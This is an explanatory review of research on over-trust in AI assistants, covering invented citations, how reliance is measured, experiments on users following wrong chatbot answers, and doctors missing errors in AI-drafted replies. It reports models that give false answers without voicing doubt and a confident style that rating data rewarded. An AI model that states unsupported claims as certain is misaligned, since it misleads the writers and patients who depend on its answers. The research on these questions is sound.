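# Over-trust in AI assistants, and whether expressed uncertainty and declined answers reduce it

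## What over-trust is and how it is measured

Over-trust in an AI assistant means believing the assistant to be more reliable than it is. AI assistants are chatbots and writing tools that run on large language models (LLMs), which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to generate new text. Much of what they write is correct, but the incorrect parts are often just as well written. Suppose a writer asks an assistant for a paragraph on sleep and memory, with a citation. The assistant cites an article that does not exist, but the reference has a believable title and names a real journal. The writer likes the paragraph, pastes it into a manuscript and submits it.

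A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement by a model. Invented references are among the easiest to count, because a reference either exists or it doesn't. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four repositories. Some references fail to match any database because of ordinary errors, such as a garbled title, so they used the failure rate from before LLMs spread as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, to 1.91% on SSRN, which holds working papers in law and the social sciences. If the trend held to December, the four repositories took in about 147,000 non-existent references in 2025. Denny, Hua and Barbre (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, verified 3 hallucinated references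 at one computing-education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026, the latter in 2.3% of that year's papers.

Tests of raw model output find far higher shares of invented citations, from 19.9% to 91.4% in the tests that Zhao and colleagues collect, depending on the model and the date. But many of the references in a finished paper never came from a model, so comparing the two sets of percentages doesn't show how many invented citations the authors caught. Of the hallucinated references in a set of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% were still in the journal version, so later readers do not catch many. A citation can also be wrong when the article exists. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes missing articles from real ones cited with the wrong authors, year or venue. Zhao and colleagues did not count this second kind of error because they looked only for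 missing titles.

### Belief and action

Trust is what the writer believed about the assistant, and reliance is what the writer did with its draft, in this case pasting and submitting it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, take this distinction from a 2004 article on automation by John Lee and Katrina See. They illustrate it with a client who doesn't trust a bank adviser but follows the adviser's advice because it is still the best option available. A writer with ten minutes to a deadline may also rely on an assistant without trusting it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons other than trust that people rely on a system, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite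 reservations about its source.

Researchers who measure both belief and behaviour find only a loose relationship between them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire answers about relying on the system correlated at r = .425 with how often they followed its advice, and so accounted for about 18% of the variation in what they did. This is a good reason to measure over-trust through behaviour, but behaviour can also mislead, since the writer with the deadline will look over-trusting even when the cause was time pressure.

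Over-reliance means following wrong output. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right and would have improved the result, as when a writer who has had one bad experience deletes a genuine reference and leaves the claim without support. Appropriate reliance means following the assistant when it is right and not when it is wrong. In a 1997 paper on automation, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". Ibrahim and colleagues begin their history of the subject with these two terms.

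Some automation research defined appropriate reliance by average accuracy. Schemmer and colleagues cite a 2008 definition under which a person who is right half the time should always defer to automation that is right 99% of the time. This is sound if the machine's errors are random, because nobody can then spot them. But if the errors have a pattern, a person who knows it can judge each case and may do better than either the person or the machine would alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore judge reliance case by case.

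Judging reliance case by case can label a sensible decision as over-reliance. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, borrows an example from Fok and Weld in which a person who is right 60% of the time defers to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and the AI turns out to be wrong. Deferring was the right strategy, but it counts as over-reliance when judged by the outcome. Most experiments judge by outcome, so some of the over-reliance they report is probably what a sensible person would do.

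### Answering, warning and declining

Suppose the model's workings give some sign that the reference is unreliable. The assistant can still give the reference plainly, which leaves the writer with no warning. It can give the reference with an uncertainty message, meaning any signal of doubt shown with an answer, such as the phrase "I could not confirm this source", a score out of 100, a coloured highlight over the doubtful words, or a standing disclaimer under the chat window. Or it can abstain, which means declining to answer because the answer is likely to be wrong. Partial abstention often suits writing tasks, because the assistant can draft the paragraph and leave a marked gap where the citation should go.

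Policy refusals can look like abstentions, but they have a different cause. An assistant asked for a forged doctor's note may decline because the request is harmful or disallowed, however well the model could write one. The user therefore can't infer from the refusal whether the answer would have been right. Counting policy refusals as abstentions can make a model with a strict content filter seem better at recognizing what it doesn't know than it is.

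### The two-stage experiment

To see whether people follow advice because it is right, researchers need to know what those people would have answered without it. In the usual two-stage design, participants answer a question alone, then see the model's advice and answer again. This design comes from psychology research on human advice, in which a "judge" makes the decision after hearing from an "advisor". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measure appropriate reliance, 20 of which use two or more stages.

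Participants give a first answer before seeing the advice so that researchers can tell following the advice from already agreeing with it. If a participant and the model both pick option B, and the participant stays with B, researchers can't tell whether the advice had any effect, so they analyse only the disagreements. Schemmer and colleagues used this design with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used it with logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and with photographs of jars of beans whose contents participants had to estimate. They also ask for a first answer because paid online participants have no stake in the question and may never engage with it if they see the advice from the start, which can artificially raise over-reliance.

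The two-stage design measures how people treat advice that contradicts an opinion they already hold. But few people draft a paragraph before asking an assistant to draft it, and a writer who has no view on which article to cite is arguably closer to a participant in a one-stage design.

### Three measures and a worked example

Bo and colleagues set out three measures, two of which they adapt from Schemmer and colleagues. All three use only cases where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer.

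- Relative reliance on the model = right advice followed ÷ all right advice that contradicted the participant
- Relative self-reliance = wrong advice rejected ÷ all wrong advice that contradicted the participant
- Appropriate reliance ratio = relative reliance on the model ÷ (1 − relative self-reliance)

The ratio's denominator, one minus relative self-reliance, is the rate at which people follow wrong advice. A ratio of 1 therefore means that people follow right and wrong advice equally often. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw no explanations from the model had a relative self-reliance of 71.87%, so they followed wrong advice 28.13% of the time. Their relative reliance on the model, the rate at which they followed right advice, was 29.59%. The ratio is about 1.05, which means they followed right advice hardly more often than wrong advice and mostly kept their first answers.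 Schemmer and colleagues read the self-reliance figure as good judgment, but the ratio doesn't support that reading.

The ratio can mislead too. In an invented example, users answer two-option questions and disagree with the assistant in 100 cases, and the assistant is right in 50 of them. The designers then add a warning.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 50) | 40 | 30 |
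| Wrong advice followed (of 50) | 30 | 20 |
| Relative reliance on the model | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 60 | 60 |

Before the warning, users make 60 correct decisions by following 40 right pieces of advice and rejecting 20 wrong ones. Afterwards they follow 30 right pieces and reject 30 wrong ones, which is also 60. Over-reliance has fallen by a third and the ratio has gone up, but users make no more correct decisions than before. If they followed 10 right pieces of advice and no wrong ones, the ratio would be infinite and they would still make 60 correct decisions.

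A distinction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains this. The paper separates how often people follow the AI when they disagree with it from how well they can tell when the AI is the better guide. The warning in the example reduced how often users followed the assistant from 70 times in 100 to 50, but it did not help them tell right advice from wrong. They followed right advice 20 percentage points more often than wrong advice both before and after the warning. Bo and colleagues found much the same with real participants. Their interventions reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

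A single score can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a remedy look more effective than it is. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations to the advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The higher score is therefore not evidence that explanations helped people catch errors. When a study reports only a combined score, it seems wise to ask for the separate rates for right and wrong advice.

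Rates are hard to compare across studies because researchers count different cases. Raees and Papangelis show that when the participant and the model both start out wrong and the participant stays wrong, some researchers count the case as over-reliance and others exclude it. Schemmer and colleagues count self-reliance only when the participant's first answer was right. Bo and colleagues also count cases in which the participant and the model give different wrong answers. On a test with five options, such as the LSAT, a participant can therefore be counted as self-reliant for rejecting wrong advice even though their final answer is wrong. This cannot happen in the invented example, because it has only two options and one of them must be right whenever the participant and the model disagree.

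### Why half-wrong advice gives no everyday error rate

Experimenters need to show participants many wrong answers to study how they react to them. The classifier in the hotel-review experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues picked reviews so that it was wrong on half the ones participants saw. Bo and colleagues also showed right and wrong advice at equal rates, and warn readers not to take the results as realistic performance. This design is good for estimating how people respond to a wrong answer, but how many errors end up in ordinary work also depends on how often the assistant is wrong.

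The invented example changes a good deal when the mix does. Keep users' behaviour exactly as in the table, but let the advice be right in 90 of the 100 disagreements. Before the warning, users follow 72 right pieces of advice and reject 4 wrong ones, for 76 correct decisions. After it they follow 54 and reject 6, for 60. The ratio rises from 1.33 to 1.5 as before, and the warning has cost 16 correct decisions. In general, if *p* is the share of disagreements in which the advice is right,

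correct decisions = *p* × relative reliance on the model + (1 − *p*) × relative self-reliance,

and a warning that makes people follow all advice less, right and wrong by the same number of points, helps only when *p* is below one half.

*p* is the assistant's accuracy on questions where it and the user disagree, which can differ from its overall accuracy. If an assistant and a user are each right on 90% of two-option questions, with independent errors, each is right in half of their disagreements. Advice that is wrong half the time is therefore realistic for this user when the two disagree. If the user is guessing, the same assistant is right in 90% of disagreements. The same warning would then make the guessing user much less accurate and leave the skilled user's accuracy about the same.

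Reweighting the experimental rates this way still assumes that people would treat each wrong answer as they did in the laboratory, and they may not. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes image-labelling experiments in which people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. In one experiment, where 10% of images contained targets, they missed more than half of the targets. Labelling images is not the same as reading AI advice, but if the effect carries over, users of an assistant that is seldom wrong will catch a smaller fraction of its errors than participants did in an experiment where half the answers were wrong.

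Figures from more natural settings are very different. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human teams answered questions with AI help. Wrong advice misled them on only 1.7% of the occasions when they had been right at first, and they missed 3.9% of their chances to take up correct help. Part of the difference arises because the 1.7% is a share of all occasions on which the teams started out right, including those on which the AI was also right. When the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10%.

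### From single answers to finished work

Passi and colleagues note that most research on appropriate reliance assumes a known correct answer and output that is wholly right or wholly wrong, and generated text often meets neither condition. A paragraph may contain nine sound claims and one invented source, and the user can keep some of it, cut some and rewrite the rest instead of accepting or rejecting the whole. Raees and Papangelis describe measures for generated output as highly underexplored. Measuring reliance also requires advice that the user can follow or reject, which an assistant doesn't give when it abstains.

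Three outcomes apply to drafts as well as to quiz answers. The first is errors in the finished work. The non-existent reference counts as an error if it is still in the manuscript when the writer submits it, no matter who could have caught it earlier. The second is time on task, which runs from the request to the finished text and includes verification (checking the output against an independent source). If an assistant flags all twelve references in a draft and one of them is false, the writer has to do twelve searches to remove one error. The third is coverage, the share of requests, or of claims in a text, for which the assistant gives an answer. An assistant that declined everything would cause no over-reliance, but its coverage would be zero and the writer would have to search for articles without its help.

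## Why people accept wrong answers from AI assistants

People usually follow the answers they get from AI assistants, and in experiments they often follow wrong answers nearly as readily as right ones. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured this in three experiments with the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question on this test has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right answer that takes some working out. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

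### How often people follow wrong answers

In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven of these questions in a university laboratory; 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, each with a short explanation. Participants with access to the chatbot opened it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

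The second figure overstates how much harm the chatbot did, partly because it leaves out the questions on which participants never opened the chat. With those included, participants followed a wrong answer on about 42% of the questions for which the chatbot had a wrong answer. The figure also counts some people who would have given the same wrong answer without the chatbot. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people tend to reach unaided, and the people who worked alone got 54.2% of the questions wrong. Participants didn't write down their own answer first, as they would in a two-stage experiment, so there is no record of who changed their answer.

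Comparing accuracy with and without the chatbot avoids both problems. People who worked alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Wrong answers therefore lowered their accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and right answers raised it by about 25. If their behaviour stayed the same, the chatbot would lower their average accuracy only if it were wrong on more than about 64% of questions. The experiment is evidence that people catch few of the chatbot's errors, but not that they do worse with an assistant than without one, because few assistants are wrong that often. People were also more confident with the chatbot, averaging 77.0 out of 100 compared with 65.3 without it, and their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers.

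Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with "cognitive offloading", in which people use a tool strategically while still thinking for themselves. The distinction is reasonable, but the experiments don't measure scrutiny. Shaw and Nave count anyone who consults the chatbot and follows a wrong answer as having surrendered. That would include a participant who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing, or one who reasoned that chatbots are usually good at puzzles.

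In the second experiment, with 485 people, participants without a time limit followed 80.3% of right answers and 74.6% of wrong ones. Participants with 30 seconds per question followed 67.4% of right answers and 72.3% of wrong ones. The time limit seems to have removed what little ability they had to tell right answers from wrong ones, although the change could have been due to chance.

Payment and feedback together did help. In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned straight away whether each answer was right. They still followed 57.7% of wrong answers, compared with 80.0% in the control group, but they followed slightly more of the right ones (92.2% against 87.6%). The gap between the two rates was about 35 points, compared with about 8 in the control group. This shows better judgment, whereas the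 warning in the earlier invented example only made users follow everything less. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Writers seldom get this kind of feedback, because nobody marks each sentence right or wrong as it goes into the manuscript.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who don't know the answer to a question can decline to give one. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people do this less often when an AI answer is available. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the model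 they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

In experiment 1a, participants with AI access could put each question to the live model. The model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so from experiment 1b onwards participants saw wrong answers recorded beforehand. In experiments 2 to 4, half of the participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for an incorrect one and got nothing for declining. In experiment 3, these participants saw a reminder of this rule at every question. Experiment 4 kept the reminders but showed the AI's answer automatically.

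| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

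In the unpaid groups of experiment 3, people without AI answered 28 of every 100 questions correctly, declined 32 and got 40 wrong. People with AI answered 11 correctly, declined 2 and got 87 wrong. Of the 47 additional errors, 30 replaced an "I don't know" and 17 replaced a correct answer. So the AI led people to give wrong answers to some questions they would otherwise have got right, as well as to questions they would have declined.

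People with AI did not seem to regard their answers as guesses. In experiment 2, participants rated their confidence after each question, and when no money was at stake, the average was 75.9 out of 100 for people with AI and 29.6 for people without it. People without AI declined to answer less often in experiment 2 than in any other experiment, and Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the confidence question encouraged them to guess.

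### What rewards and penalties changed

The researchers expected money to make people decline more often, and expected AI access to weaken this effect. They found no sign that it did. In experiment 3, money raised the rate of declining by about 9 percentage points without AI and about 6 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people with AI almost never declined when no money was involved, so even with money they declined far less often than people without AI.

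Money had a clearer effect on accuracy. Among people with AI, it raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 16% in experiment 3 and from 7% to 14% in experiment 4, but it made no difference to people without AI. This closed about a third of the accuracy gap between people with and without AI. One reason is probably that paid participants asked for less advice. In experiment 3 they consulted the AI on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for unpaid participants. In experiment 4 participants could not avoid seeing the advice, so the paid ones must also have rejected more of it.

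Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only for someone more than 50% sure of being right. Paid participants with AI in experiment 3 got about 76% of the questions wrong and 16% right, for an average loss of about 36 cents over six questions. Those without AI would have lost about 3 cents. The basic fee for taking part was only 30 pence, so the loss was not trivial for this task, but the result is weak evidence of how people behave when their job or health is at stake.

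### What advice that is almost always wrong can show

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that following the advice cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was almost always wrong. But the participants may still have had sensible reasons to rely on it. Nobody told them that the AI was unreliable on these questions, and they got no feedback that would have shown it, so they had only their experience of other chatbots to go on. When the researchers put the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, those models were often correct on all but the one about Monica's vehicle, so it was not foolish for participants to expect a decent answer.

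Users may also get little warning that an answer is wrong. In the vehicle question, Monica drives a Toyota Aygo, but none of the three assistants answered correctly or indicated that it didn't know. GPT-5.5 answered that she rides a scooter, Claude that she drives a Toyota Auris, and Gemini that she has no car of her own.

The experiment shows that people can give up both their doubts and their correct answers when an AI's answer is available, even if they haven't asked for it. It can't be used to estimate an everyday error rate, for the same reason as experiments in which half the advice is wrong, and it can't show whether the fall in "I don't know" responses is bad on balance. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same fall would have meant people were answering more questions correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" responses fall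 as much when the advice is usually correct. They did not record whether participants checked the advice elsewhere, and all the questions were of one kind.

### Confidence inferred from speed and competence

People may accept wrong answers partly because they infer how sure an assistant is, even when it gives no indication. People often do this with each other. Someone who answers at once usually sounds surer than someone who pauses, and the pause often reflects doubt. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) ran seven experiments, with 52 to 113 participants each, to examine whether people judge machines' confidence in the same way.

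In the first, participants watched another agent decide which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident the agent seemed, from 0 to 100. They rated it as more confident when it responded faster, when the pattern was easier to see and when the choice was correct. Participants sometimes believed the agent was another person and sometimes believed it was a robot. The researchers generated the behaviour of both from the same data, so they performed identically, but participants rated the robot's confidence at 54.2 on average and the person's at 45.7.

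In the fourth experiment, the agents decided which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, a task closer to what people ask of a chatbot. Participants again rated the algorithm as more confident than the person, and faster answers as more confident than slower ones, but their ratings did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect answers. In the visual task, participants could often see that a choice was wrong. They were probably less able to do so with population figures, but they could still judge by speed. A person who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar subject is in a similar position.

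People also assume an algorithm is more confident when it has been accurate in the past. In the seventh experiment, participants first watched two algorithms make choices and saw whether each choice was right. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The researchers then made both 65% accurate and stopped giving feedback, but participants still rated the formerly better algorithm as more confident. If this carries over to assistants, a writer whose assistant has handled routine emails well may assume its confidence is just as high for an obscure citation, and may trust the citation more than the model's own estimate would justify.

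These agents were robots and algorithms that chose between two options and produced no text, so the results on speed in particular may not transfer to chatbots. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* describes an experiment in which people who waited 9 or 20 seconds for a chatbot's answer rated it more favourably than people who waited 2 seconds, although the answers were the same. They took the delay to mean that the machine was thinking. The delay changed their ratings but not their use of the chatbot, so it isn't clear that speed affects reliance at all. The findings on reputation seem more useful here. They also fit a pattern in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, where people who trusted AI more opened the chat more often and followed more of its wrong answers. On its own, that pattern is weak evidence about causes, because participants filled in the trust questionnaire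 after using the chatbot.

### Conversational style

A friendly, conversational assistant can make false information more believable. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) asked 477 people to try what they described as a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and got back false information in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. Participants found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, according to Liao in McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, an article from Penn State University.

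Liao and Sundar explain this through the "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and can't detect emotions. People who apply it are somewhat wary of a machine's output. The conversational style made participants less likely to apply it, so they trusted the assistant more. On this account, friendliness increases trust without giving people any more reason to think the claim is true.

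The same experiment tested a remedy. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Before continuing, a second group had to click a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. A third group could choose whether to click the button, and a fourth had no way to check. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of the participants who could choose to check did so.

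People who choose to check may already be more sceptical, so the difference between clickers and non-clickers in the optional group may partly reflect that scepticism. The required button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to use it, but it also takes everyone's time. Because the assistant gave every participant false information, the experiment can't show how the buttons affect belief in true information, which a check should ideally raise. The study also measured belief in the claims, not reliance on them.

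A tool like this needs something reliable to check against. That is feasible for a claim about ginger and cancer, and for a citation, which a program can look up in a database. It would be much harder for a claim about what a source means or whether an argument follows. Many people also don't use the check when it is optional. Slightly more than half of the participants skipped it, although it took only one click.

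### Plain statements and the words around them

People tend to respond to an answer stated without comment as if the assistant had said it was certain. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that the language models of the time rarely expressed uncertainty unprompted, even when their answers were wrong. When the researchers prompted the models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the models' confident answers were incorrect. In experiments, participants relied heavily on the models' answers whether or not those answers contained words of certainty.

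The error rate comes from an older generation of models and is only of historical interest. The finding about readers is probably less dated, since it concerns how people interpret a statement made without caveats. In ordinary conversation, listeners can reasonably take such a statement as a sign of confidence, because a colleague who isn't sure of a date will usually say so. That inference fails with an assistant that leaves out its doubts, and a page it drafts may contain dozens of these statements.

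Zhou and colleagues also found that users' own preferences may have contributed to the confident style that misleads them. Developers train models partly on human ratings of alternative answers, and in the rating data the researchers examined, people marked down answers that expressed uncertainty.

People can also rely on the same wording to different degrees in different settings. A second 2024 paper led by Zhou, *Rel-A.I.*, argues that researchers should judge a model's expressions of confidence by how people respond to them, not only by how well they match the model's accuracy. The experiments varied the subject of the question and added greetings that conveyed warmth or competence, such as "I'm happy to help!" People relied 10% more on models when the question involved a calculation, and 30% more on models they perceived as more competent. A greeting contains no information about whether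 the answer is correct. If it still changes how much people rely on the answer, designers can't assume that a hedging phrase tested in one setting will work equally well in another.

### Users who reject or ignore good answers

Some people don't defer to AI assistants, which can lower their accuracy when the assistant is right. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants, whom the researchers call "Independents", used the chatbot once or not at all. Their accuracy was about the same whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong, so its errors did them little harm, but they also got little benefit from it. In the unpaid group of the third experiment, when the chatbot was set to be right, Independents answered 47.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.2% for people who used it at least twice. When it was set to be wrong, Independents answered 41.9% correctly,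 compared with 26.8% for the regular users. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so differences in ability or interest may explain some of the gap.

People also sometimes reject right answers that they asked for, which is under-reliance. Participants in the first experiment overrode 7.3% of the right answers they had requested, and those without a time limit in the second overrode about a fifth. They overrode wrong answers somewhat more often, which suggests that most were using at least some judgment.

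Under-reliance was far more common in the hotel-review experiment described earlier, where people followed only about 30% of the right advice that contradicted them. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that research on human advice also usually finds people giving it too little weight, moving only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards the adviser's. The hotel-review participants had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants had not, and had chosen to ask. The tasks and machines also differed. Marcoccia and colleagues' fourth experiment suggests that choosing to ask is not the main factor, because unrequested answers suppressed "I don't know" just as strongly. Having already formed an opinion may matter more, although none of these experiments varied that directly. If it does, people will be most likely to accept an assistant's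 errors on questions they have not yet tried to answer themselves.

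## Over-trust when the assistant writes the draft

People who ask an assistant for a draft have usually not written one themselves, so they have no earlier answer to compare it with. To test how well doctors catch errors in this situation, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to messages from fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained a significant error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, a trade-press account of the experiment, lists the errors: a typo in the name of a medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes) treated as a stomach bug.

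*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a PcMED Project summary for clinicians, reports that 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty AI drafts on average. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all of them. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unchanged. In a survey after the task, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

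For each faulty reply, at least 65% of the doctors missed the error, but no more than 45% sent the reply unedited. So at least 20% edited the reply and still left the error in.

The experiment had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their replies from scratch, and some of those doctors might also have mistaken ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. It therefore shows that doctors left errors in the drafts, but not that they made more errors with drafts than they would have made without them. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it because they didn't vary the share of faulty drafts.

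### Many claims in one text

Even a reliable assistant will often produce a draft with an error in it. Suppose each claim in a draft has a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others. A draft with 20 claims then has a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of containing no errors. If the writer catches a third of the errors, as the doctors did on average, the chance that the finished text has no errors rises to about 67%. To raise it to 90%, the writer would have to catch more than four errors in five. The average draft contains only 0.6 errors, so most of the claims the writer checks will be right.

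Real errors are not independent, since a model is more likely to get an obscure citation wrong than a well-known date. A writer who knows this can check the citations first, but invented references are usually mixed in with real ones. Zhao and colleagues found few papers full of unmatched references and many with one or two. On arXiv, a server for preprints in physics, mathematics and computing, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Spot-checking two or three references will therefore often miss an invented one.

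### Subject knowledge

Knowing the subject should help a writer notice errors. Zhao and colleagues found that authors who cited non-existent papers had published 62% less than comparable authors on arXiv and 27% less in PubMed Central, a database of biomedical journal articles. The researchers suggest that less experienced authors know the literature less well and so find invented references harder to spot. Less experienced authors may also use AI more, which would produce the same pattern even if they checked references just as carefully.

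An experiment with mammograms separates these explanations better, because every radiologist saw the same advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings, some of them wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists, working in their own specialty, got more than half of those cases wrong.

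Professional writers can be just as deferential. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes journalists who turned AI-written scripts into videos without fixing phrases that the AI had made up, even though the errors were obvious and the journalists had more expertise in the field than the AI.

### What edits reveal

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) proposes measuring over-reliance by how little the finished text differs from the AI's suggestions. Such measures capture how much the assistant shaped the text, but not whether the user trusted it too much. For example, someone who sent a sound draft unchanged would score as relying on the assistant somewhat more heavily than someone who changed only the greeting in a faulty draft.

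In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. They rated the drafts about as good as their own reports, so the light editing may have been appropriate. They reported no clear time savings, because they were responsible for the reports and had to check everything. Someone who saw only the text could not have known how carefully they had checked it.

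Drafts can also influence the edits people make. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 beginners writing audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is on screen. Each participant wrote one description from scratch and edited AI drafts of higher and lower quality. The better drafts saved time and effort, while the worse ones led to more deletion and major rewriting. But some participants kept close to the draft's wording even while revising it, and they did not always correct subtle inaccuracies, much as some of the doctors rewrote text around errors they left in place.

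Outside experiments, people can discard a draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies. Staff seem to choose drafts with some care. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to count errors in 1,570 drafts. The 132 drafts that staff used contained 36 errors, an average of 0.27 per draft, compared with 0.69 in the drafts they discarded.

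This result is more encouraging than the doctors' two-thirds miss rate, but the two are compatible. Staff may be good at rejecting drafts that are poor overall but bad at finding a single error in one that looks usable. The checker examined the drafts, not the messages staff sent, so nobody knows how many of the 36 errors reached patients.

### Omissions

A writer can check a false statement by looking it up, but can notice an omission only by knowing what the draft should have contained. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, gives this as a reason that omissions may be especially hard to find.

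AI reviewers also seem to have difficulty noticing omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. In all seven that they missed, Litvak had deleted information. This suggests that a second model asked to check a draft would miss some omissions, but the experiment didn't test people.

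The evidence from people is weaker. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, 15 of the 20 doctors missed the ketoacidosis, which was visible in the patient's message but absent from the reply. But at least 13 also missed the misspelled medicine, which anyone could have seen on the screen. Four errors are too few to show that omissions are harder to catch. In the comparison of used and discarded drafts, failure to escalate urgent care was 1.1 percentage points more common in the drafts that staff used, which also hints at a problem with omissions. But staff used only 132 drafts, so one or two messages could account for that difference.

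Omissions may be harder to find, and they also limit what an uncertainty message can do. A coloured highlight can mark only doubtful words that appear in the draft, so it can't show that a warning about a blood clot is missing. Partial abstention works better if the model detects that something is missing, because it can leave a visible gap for the writer to fill, but a model that hasn't detected the emergency won't leave that gap.

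### Polish

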